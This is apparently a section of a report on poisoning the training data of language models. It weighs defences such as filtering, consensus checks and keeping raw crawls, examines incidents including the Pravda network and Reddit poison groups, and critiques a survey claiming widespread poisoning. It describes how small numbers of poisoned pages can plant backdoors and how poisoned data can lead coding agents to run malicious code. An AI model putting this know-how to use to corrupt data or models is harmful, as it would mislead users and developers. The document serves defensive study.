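Rewriting scraped pages with a model defends fairly well against backdoors with odd-looking triggers but poorly against false claims. It also makes false claims harder to catch, because a scruffy comment about payroll tax becomes a smooth encyclopaedic sentence that a later reviewer has less reason to doubt. A coordinated campaign would use plain false claims anyway. Rewriting removes few pages, so its other main drawbacks are the computing power it uses and any details the model may garble.

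### Choosing sources and leaving out comments

The simplest control is to scrape fewer sites. The accounting firm could scrape only the tax authority, some professional bodies and two forums with active moderators, and would still have thousands of useful pages. A developer of base models can't review 36 million domains this way. The NSA calls notional judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient".

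*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the preparation of web text in 34 languages for a European model. The developers examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and blocked the bad ones, along with sites on official lists of banned propaganda outlets. They still found Russian propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

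This removed only about 5% of the Russian documents, but they must have included honest history and war reporting as well as propaganda. A model trained this way will learn less about the subjects on which its users most need it to be reliable.

Blocking bad domains does little to stop text that spreads by copying. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million documents in a large web dataset that shared substantial phrasing with Chinese state-coordinated media. Only about 12% of them came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still have kept the other 88%.

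Graf and colleagues suggest a narrower measure, in which the extraction program treats comments separately from the main text so that a developer can drop them or filter them more strictly. This seems well worth doing for news sites and blogs, since it would close most of the route the researchers measured and lose mainly small talk and the occasional useful correction. It doesn't work for help forums, where the replies are the reason to scrape the page. Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account, which would suit forums better. Neither measure affects an attacker who sets up their own websites.

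### Agreement between independent sites

For crawled data, the NSA recommends relying on consensus. For example, the developer of an image model might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. The idea comes from Carlini and colleagues, who suggested it as a possible direction but left the details to others because the right test depends on how a developer uses the data.

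Captioned pictures are easy to match across sites, but paragraphs are harder because two honest accountants will explain the same tax rule in different words. A program would first have to work out what each page claims and then compare the claims. That is feasible for a few thousand pages about record-keeping, but doing it for billions of pages on every subject would require a separate research project.

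Suppose the accounting firm accepts a statement about tax only if five domains agree. An obscure exemption that appears only on the tax authority's site and two specialist blogs would fail this test, even though the tax authority is the best source. Voting among models has the same problem with rare facts. The firm would need an exception for official sources, so it would again have to judge whom to trust.

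The test also fails if the sites aren't independent, as when forty sites reprint one press release. One person can also comment on forty blogs, so a sensible rule would count only text by a site's own authors. State media are a harder problem because other outlets and ordinary users repeat the official wording voluntarily. The risk is greatest in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. A consensus rule in such a language could favour a government's version over the truth.

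Still, checking for agreement between sites makes an attack harder, because someone who wants to mislead the firm about record-keeping would have to get the same falsehood onto five sites the firm scrapes instead of one. The check seems most useful for flagging claims for review. If a claim appears on a single forum and contradicts the tax authority, an accountant should look at it.

### Duplicates and quality filters

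Deduplication deletes the repetition needed to check whether sites agree. A developer who wants to do both has to count the sites before removing the copies.

Removing duplicate pages did not remove the comments in the HalfLife study, because each was on an otherwise unique page. Comparing paragraphs is more promising. Bergmanis and colleagues used a program that marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before. It would probably catch one comment pasted onto thousands of blogs. It would also catch legitimate repetition, such as quotations from a statute, although one copy normally remains. But a campaign can have a language model write each comment differently to avoid detection, and comparing paragraphs takes a lot of computation. Bergmanis and colleagues had too much English text to run their program on it, so they relied on whatever deduplication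 the original datasets' curators had done.

Quality filters remove far more text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that one well-known set of filters kept 13% of the tokens in a Common Crawl sample and another kept 2.1%.

The filters mostly check the form of the text rather than whether it is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers faulty material. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples, yet 93.6% of them passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. A trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate for another type of tool's output from 16.4% to 91.9%. The researchers also found a little of this material already in Common Crawl, and a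 single page in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset.

Filters give some protection even when they can't recognise poisoned pages. If they discard 94.5% of all pages, poisoned or not, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final set needs about 18 times as many in the crawl. This helps against backdoors, which depend on the number of poisoned examples. It helps much less against false facts, because their share of the text about a subject stays roughly the same.

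### Waiting, and keeping the crawl

A delay before using new text would help with Wikipedia, because volunteers would have time to correct false edits, but not with abandoned blogs, where no one is there to remove false comments.

Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new user comments as riskier. The accounting firm could do this cheaply by scraping its forums monthly and holding back any reply less than a month old. A developer crawling the whole web would lose many pages by requiring an earlier copy of each. In the crawl that Vaughan and Nagel describe, 783 million addresses, or 36%, had never appeared in an earlier Common Crawl archive. The lost pages would include most of those about recent events. Comparing crawls also does little against a campaign whose organisers can plan a few months ahead.

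Since all of these controls let something through, a developer should be able to find bad text afterwards. That requires keeping the raw pages as well as the extracted text, because extraction can remove the separation between an article and the comments under it. One month of Common Crawl takes up 79 tebibytes (about 87 trillion bytes) even when compressed. Storing only the pages that passed the filters would take much less space, and the accounting firm's crawl would fit on a laptop. Unlike most of the other controls, keeping the crawl does not reduce coverage.

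The developer also needs to know which pages the model learned from. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run in which the order of the documents can be reproduced exactly. If a page later proved to be poisoned, an auditor could work out when the model was trained on it, and the developer could restart from a version saved before that point. But knowing exactly what a model was trained on doesn't show that the text is true. About 80% of that model's 450 billion tokens came from the web, and its makers relied on the filters of the public datasets they used instead of filtering again.

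Removing poisoned text from the training set is easy if it all came from one forum. It is much harder if a campaign used thousands of sites and varied its wording, because the developer must then search for an idea rather than a web address. The developer must also retrain the model after removing the text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report on propaganda in Common Crawl, calls a full and extremely expensive retrain the only fix once harmful text is in a model's parameters. The accounting firm can repeat its fine-tuning over a weekend, but the maker of its base model would hesitate to retrain that model.

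### Licensed data or the open web

Given these limits, some developers would rather not scrape at all. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. It reports that two seven-billion-parameter models trained on this text performed about as well as models trained with similar amounts of computing on unlicensed text, such as the first two generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that a developer can build a capable model this way, but it doesn't show that the model would match today's best.

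Openly licensed collections are built mostly to address copyright and consent, but they should help with security too. A team can investigate 30 sources individually, learn who moderates each one and agree on hashes. By contrast, *The German Commons* (2025) notes that the origin of web content is hard to establish. An open licence doesn't guarantee that text is true, though, and bad edits can still reach snapshots of Wikipedia, which is openly licensed.

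The main objection to relying on openly licensed text is that there is too little of it. *The German Commons* offers 154 billion tokens of German, about a seventieth of the 11 trillion in NIST's example of a large model, and smaller languages have far less. A developer who gave up the web would also lose much of what people write about recent events, niche software and everyday problems, including most of the forum answers that the accounting firm wanted.

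Mohri and colleagues trained models on small samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters, and found that sufficiently large models did best on the unfiltered text if they trained for long enough. Some models also benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. If this holds at full scale, developers with enough computing power will want to filter less, and they will lose the protection that discarding most pages provides.

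But the experiment measured how well models predict ordinary text, and a backdoor barely affects that. Mohri and colleagues say that false content that looks identical to good text could do harm, but that they didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. Their finding is reassuring about the average page, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred poisoned pages among billions.

Later safeguards may not correct the effects of corrupted text in scraped data. Instruction tuning may not remove a backdoor. Checks against a reference database and programs that review an agent's actions would do little about a model's slight preference for one payroll tool.

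The better choice depends on how much text a developer needs. The accounting firm should fine-tune only on sources it can name, because a few thousand good pages are enough and an accountant can read a meaningful share of them. Makers of large base models probably can't do without the web yet, but they can drop comments from ordinary pages, keep the raw copies, and save their most carefully checked data for the end of training, when it may weaken the effect of any corrupted text that got through. If the firm followed the NSA's advice strictly, it would also have to reject most of the base models it could buy, because their makers trained them on crawled pages that nobody could fully check.

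## Incidents, surveys and certification records

Outsiders can get text into a web crawl, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model. It is much less clear how often anyone does this to a real developer. In the recent incidents described here, people sabotaged code, spread malware or misled search tools, but little evidence suggests that they changed a commercial model through its training data. The most widely quoted survey of victims is hard to believe, and research on certification has mostly measured outcomes other than security.

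### Sabotage at ByteDance

In November 2024 Chinese media reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was suing a former doctoral intern over an internal project to train a model. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that the intern had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance had dismissed him in August. In the lawsuit it sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

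These are one side's allegations. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reports that ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit and that the former intern did not immediately answer emails. The company claimed that he had disrupted a research project but not its official projects or other business. That may be true, but a company in this position has good reason to play down the damage.

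The reported allegations concern code and training tasks, not training data, so checking a hash of the dataset would not have revealed the interference. Restricting who can write to the code (control 8.4 in ISO 27001) would have helped only partly, because people who work on training usually need to change the training code. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been more likely to stop the alleged interference. Logs on a system the accused couldn't edit would have shown who changed what, and might have ended the interference within the first month.

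Sabotage that disrupts training draws attention because engineers investigate when their runs go wrong. An employee who quietly added 250 poisoned tickets to the accounting firm's archive would cause no disruption. The insider cases that become public are therefore probably the disruptive ones, and they provide little evidence of how many others there are.

### A compromised AI library

Attacks through suppliers have clearer victims but an even weaker link to training data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which first published the supply-chain guidance that eight countries later issued together, describes a 2024 attack on a published AI library. People who installed the library also unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency on their computers. The Directorate also cites 2025 research showing that people still upload model files containing malicious content to popular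 sharing platforms, where security checks fail to flag them.

Neither account suggests that the attackers altered training data, although a malicious library can often do so. They seem to have preferred mining because it earns money immediately. A backdoor would earn money only if somebody trained a model on the data, deployed it, and gave the attacker a way to use the trigger.

AI agents may give criminals a more obvious reason to poison datasets, because an agent that can run commands on a programmer's computer is more useful to them than a chatbot that recommends the wrong payroll tool. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft's security research and AI red teams, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

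A checksum would have stopped the mining software only if the attacker had been able to replace the file but not the published checksum. The accounting firm would get more protection from testing new versions on an isolated machine and waiting a few weeks before adopting them, which gives other users time to notice a problem. With a list of its software components, the firm could identify which computers to clean. It should then compare the ticket archive with hashes stored elsewhere, in case the library had also altered the archived tickets.

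### The Pravda websites

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported testing ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 34% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%, according to NewsGuard figures reprinted by infoDOCKET (2025).

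Some journalists presented this as an attack on training data. For example, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) does so in its title, but quotes NewsGuard as describing an attempt to infiltrate "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots", which is the data a chatbot finds in a live search while it answers a question. A chatbot can repeat a false story from a search result even if nobody has corrupted its training data.

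A smaller, peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of false claims. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

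The two results differ partly because the testers chose questions and counted answers differently. The researchers who ran the audit object that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. They used five of NewsGuard's questions, which produced 14 of the 34 citations. The other 20 came from questions they wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

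They conclude that the main cause is data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. If only one website has written about a supposed laboratory, a search will find that website. This explanation does not require anyone to have "groomed" the models, which means flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will absorb it.

But people can also fill a data void on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps, and an article on the security site Lawfare describes false stories that spread across fringe websites until AI systems pick them up. The audit is therefore good evidence of how the false claims reached the chatbots, but weaker evidence of what the people behind Pravda intended.

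Defenders need to know whether false claims reach a model's answers through its training data or through web search. Neither study shows that Pravda changed any model's parameters. In the audit, 17 false answers did not cite a Pravda link as support, and these could have come from training data, other websites or fabrication by the model. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help to distinguish these explanations. The audit was also small, with 13 questions asked in English on a single day.

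State-controlled text reaches training data in bulk. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* identifies 118 million articles from state media, in 114 languages, in the FineWeb collections of web text. Many of these articles may be accurate, and most were presumably written for human readers, but they can slant a model without anyone having poisoned it.

The best control also depends on whether the text reaches the model through search or training. A company that runs a chatbot can remove 150 known domains from its search results in an afternoon, with immediate effect. Using the same list to filter training data would keep the sites out of the next training set but would not change a model already trained on them. Because Pravda republishes other people's text, a program that removes near-identical paragraphs should also delete most of the copies, though the original on a state broadcaster's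 site could remain. If the accounting firm's assistant searches the web when answering customers, the firm needs an approved list of sites for those searches as well as for its training data.

### Activists on Reddit

Opponents of AI have also tried to corrupt the text that crawlers collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes r/poison, a Reddit group that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups post false stories in the style of the honest personal accounts that AI companies value. They once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

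Here too, the story affected a search tool, but that does not show that it entered any model's training data. A different project, Poison Fountain, provides better evidence on training, but Zhang and colleagues found only traces of its output in public web data. Companies that run their own crawlers may have collected more.

A simple check for agreement between sources would have stopped the rabies story. News sites worldwide would lead with the death of an American president within minutes, so a summary that relied on a few Reddit posts should have failed the check.

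Developers can also exclude a forum whose members announce that they are posting falsehoods, but they can't exclude members who post elsewhere without announcing it. The activists oppose AI companies, but it was DuckDuckGo's users who read the false summary. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of such collateral damage.

### The claim that attackers are "already poisoning" data

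Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from hostile Twitter users in 2016, is a clearer example of corrupted training data than any of these four cases. But the supply-chain guidance that NCSC-NZ and its partners issued in March 2026 makes the much stronger claim that "joint reporting on AI data security" has confirmed that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data".

The guidance gives no reference beside this claim. The reporting is almost certainly the May 2025 sheet *AI Data Security*, because the guidance refers readers to it a few lines earlier and the October 2025 edition calls it a joint publication.

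The sentence in the NSA's sheet that comes closest to describing an actual incident is "Malicious actors employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process." It is part of a general explanation of attacks on machine learning, and the sheet does not name any attacker, victim, date or model. The works cited nearby are a survey of large AI models, an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and a US Department of Homeland Security study of how to reduce such threats.

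The sheet is more specific about poisoned web datasets, but it relies on 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that such attacks were feasible but found no sign that anyone had carried one out. The NSA's description of these techniques as "viable threats" is therefore fair. The 2026 guidance, however, presents a demonstration that the attacks would work as confirmation that attackers are carrying them out.

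The agencies may know more than they can publish, since several of them are intelligence services and the FBI helped write the 2025 sheet. If they have evidence of real attacks, readers can't tell from the guidance how many there were, which data they affected or which controls failed. The published experiments give a firm enough reason to prepare for poisoning, but it can't use the guidance to estimate how likely an attack is.

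The same passage in the guidance mentions other research from 2025, which found that "several organisations" had been victims of data poisoning. The October edition gave the figure as "around 25% of organisations", and the official list of changes does not mention the edit. The agencies seem to have removed survey percentages in general, so they may not have doubted this figure in particular. An estimate that 65% of organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks became "the majority", and 13% with breaches of their AI systems became "several".

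### The survey behind "one in four"

The 25% figure is close to the result of a survey that IO (2025) announced a month before the first edition of the guidance. IO, formerly called ISMS.online, sells software that helps organisations comply with ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and many other standards. It hired the market research firm Censuswide to question 3,001 cybersecurity and information security managers, 2,000 in Britain and 1,001 in the United States, between 23 July and 7 August 2025. About 780 of them (26%) reported AI data poisoning in the previous year.

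Poisoning was one item in a list of security incidents that respondents could say their business had experienced. Muncaster (2025), in *The state of information security report 2025*, gives these results:

| Incident in the previous 12 months | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% |
| Phishing | 30% |
| Malware | 29% |
| Cloud breach | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% |
| Social engineering | 21% |
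| Deepfakes | 20% |
| Ransomware | 19% |

It is hard to accept that data poisoning was almost as common as phishing and more common than ransomware. Anyone with an email address can receive a phishing message, but only an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model has training data for an attacker to poison. If a third of the respondents' organisations train or fine-tune models, 78% of them would have to have had their data poisoned, and noticed it, within a single year.

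Muncaster attributes the result to the growth of in-house systems built on LLMs. He also reports that 79% of respondents had adopted new technologies, but the question was about "artificial intelligence, machine learning or blockchain for security". A firm that bought a spam filter that uses machine learning could truthfully answer yes, so the figure doesn't show how many firms train their own models.

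IO's announcement defines data poisoning as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems to plant backdoors, sabotage performance or manipulate results. The definition is sensible, but IO does not say whether respondents saw it. A manager who saw only the words "AI data poisoning" might have counted a chatbot that repeated a false search result, a malicious instruction hidden in an email, or a spreadsheet full of errors. None of these is poisoning in this report's sense unless somebody deliberately put the material into training data.

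Other answers in the survey also look too high. 71% of respondents said their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. That would mean more than 2,000 fines, far more than regulators in the two countries are known to impose. And 28% said they required suppliers to meet ISO 42001, a standard then less than two years old. Some respondents may have ticked options too readily or misunderstood them.

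Censuswide surveyed individuals, so two managers from one company could count as two victims. "One in four security managers" would be a more accurate headline than "one in four organizations".

### Whether victims could have known

Even a careful manager with a clear definition would struggle to answer the question, because benchmarks and detection tools often miss poisoning. If about 780 organisations had really discovered poisoned training data, they would have been far better at finding it than most researchers are. Yet 86% of respondents said they felt prepared to detect, defend against and recover from data poisoning.

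The survey could also have missed real victims, because a firm unaware of a dormant backdoor would have reported no incident. It can't provide even a lower limit on the number of victims, because nobody checked the cases that respondents did report.

Professionals in another poll were more willing to admit that they didn't know. *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, from the professional association ISACA, reports on a February 2026 survey of 681 people in technology audit, security and related jobs. A third did not know whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their organisation. Such attacks include some with visible results, such as a payment stolen through a convincing fake email, whereas poisoned training data may leave no visible result for years.

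IO's commercial interest is another reason for caution. Its chief executive used the announcement to recommend frameworks such as ISO 42001, which IO's software helps customers adopt. This does not make the number false, and a university that asked the same question would also have had trouble with undefined terms and undetectable attacks.

A more useful survey would include only organisations that train or fine-tune models. Respondents who reported poisoning would then describe which data was affected, how they discovered it and how it affected the model. An answer such as "We found 40 altered labels during an audit" would be more useful than a hundred ticked boxes. IO also surveyed 1,020 people in 2024, but the later report's comparison of the two years leaves out data poisoning, so there is no trend to examine.

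### How many certificates there are

Any protection that ISO 27001 certification gives against data poisoning would already reach many organisations. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives a worldwide total of 96,709 certificates, covering 179,877 sites. ISO (2009) counted at least 9,246 certificates at the end of 2008.

The tenfold rise is only a rough guide to growth, because the survey's counts do not seem comparable from year to year. Its total for ISO 9001, the much older standard for quality management, rises from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024. The number of certified organisations is unlikely to have grown by three quarters in a year. The 2024 figures come from an international database of certificates, which may have captured more existing certificates.

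The 2024 table has no row for ISO 42001, so it does not show how many organisations hold a certificate for managing AI. It also does not separate companies that develop AI models from other holders of ISO 27001 certificates, such as banks and call centres.

A total of this kind can't show whether the certified scope includes anyone's training data, which matters most for an AI developer. The accounting firm should therefore ask the maker of its base model where it stores its web crawl and whether the certificate covers that system, since a logo on the maker's website shows neither.

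### Whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches

Research on ordinary data breaches might at least show whether certification improves security in general. The simplest evidence in its favour comes from PECB, a business that works in certification. Its *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* found, as its title states, no certificate holders among the victims.

This is to be expected if few companies were certified. By PECB's own figures, fewer than 24,000 certificates existed worldwide at the end of 2014. If one in fifty large companies had a certificate and certification had no effect, a list of 20 breached companies would still contain no certified ones about two-thirds of the time. The comparison would be evidence about certification's effect only if PECB also knew how many similar companies were certified and had not been breached.

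In a thesis on ISO 27001, Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches from 2014–15 and 2019–24. He identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of the standard that matter most for preventing breaches. This is useful for deciding where to spend money, but a sample of breaches leaves out the organisations that avoided one, so by itself it can't show how much certification lowers the risk.

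Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 certified companies in Germany about their reasons for adopting ISO 27001, the obstacles they met and the effects they noticed. The survey had no uncertified comparison group, and managers who have spent a year preparing for an audit may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

Investors seem to approve of certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 public announcements of ISO 27001 certificates and finds a statistically significant positive reaction in share prices. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) uses a similar approach to study both ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials, a less extensive scheme. But share prices reflect expected earnings, so a certificate could raise them by helping the company win contracts, even if its security stayed the same.

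None of these studies estimates the percentage by which certification reduces the chance of a breach, which is the figure a buyer would want. It is hard to estimate because firms choose whether to seek a certificate. Companies with good security may find it easier to get one, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Companies that attackers often target may be keener to get one, and some firms improve their security only after a breach, either of which would make certification look less effective than it is.

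Researchers can partly avoid this problem when an outside event, such as a new government directive, pushes certain firms to adopt controls they would otherwise have ignored. Economists who used this approach with survey data from Israeli firms found that adopting more security controls did make a cyber incident less likely. This is encouraging for management systems, whose purpose is to get firms to choose and maintain controls. However, the finding concerns ordinary incidents, and it does not show that a certificate adds anything to the controls or that the controls keep false answers out of a training set.

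### Why poisoning rates are hard to compare

No study seems to compare how often organisations with and without a management system suffer data poisoning. Such a study would have all the problems of the research on breaches and several more.

The most serious problem with comparing incident records is that organisations with better systems would probably detect more poisoning. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 certified firms and 1,000 uncertified ones that all train models, and that certification halves the rate of poisoning, so attackers poison the data of 5 certified firms and 10 uncertified ones. The certified firms check their data carefully and discover 60% of the attacks, while the others discover 20%. The researchers would record three cases among the certified firms and two among the others, and might conclude that certification makes poisoning more likely.

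If attacks are rare, the study would also have to be very large. With attack rates of 1% and 0.5% a year, researchers would need about 4,700 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if firms noticed every attack. If firms noticed only one attack in ten, each group would need about 47,000 firms, nearly half the number of ISO 27001 certificates in the 2024 count. Most certificate holders probably don't train models.

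Shared suppliers further complicate the comparison, because certified and uncertified firms download the same public datasets and build on the same base models. If somebody poisoned a popular base model, firms in both groups would inherit the backdoor, and the quality of their own management systems would make little difference. Researchers would have to trace each case to its origin before counting it for or against certification. Firms may also be unwilling to report a poisoned model if the law doesn't require it.

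A test with planted errors would be more practical. With management's consent, researchers could add harmless, marked errors to a firm's data without telling the engineers, then count how many remained when the training set was ready. At the accounting firm, they might change invoice numbers in 50 archived tickets and add 50 invented answers to the scraped pages. They would remove any remaining errors before the training run.

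Such a test measures whether a firm catches corrupted data, so it doesn't depend on how often real attackers strike. To deal with the selection problem, researchers could recruit firms that all want an AI management system, choose half of them at random to set one up immediately, and ask the others to wait a year. Comparing the two halves would show how much the system improved detection. Results for the altered tickets and the invented web answers would be worth reporting separately, since a management system could easily improve detection of the tickets but not of the web answers.
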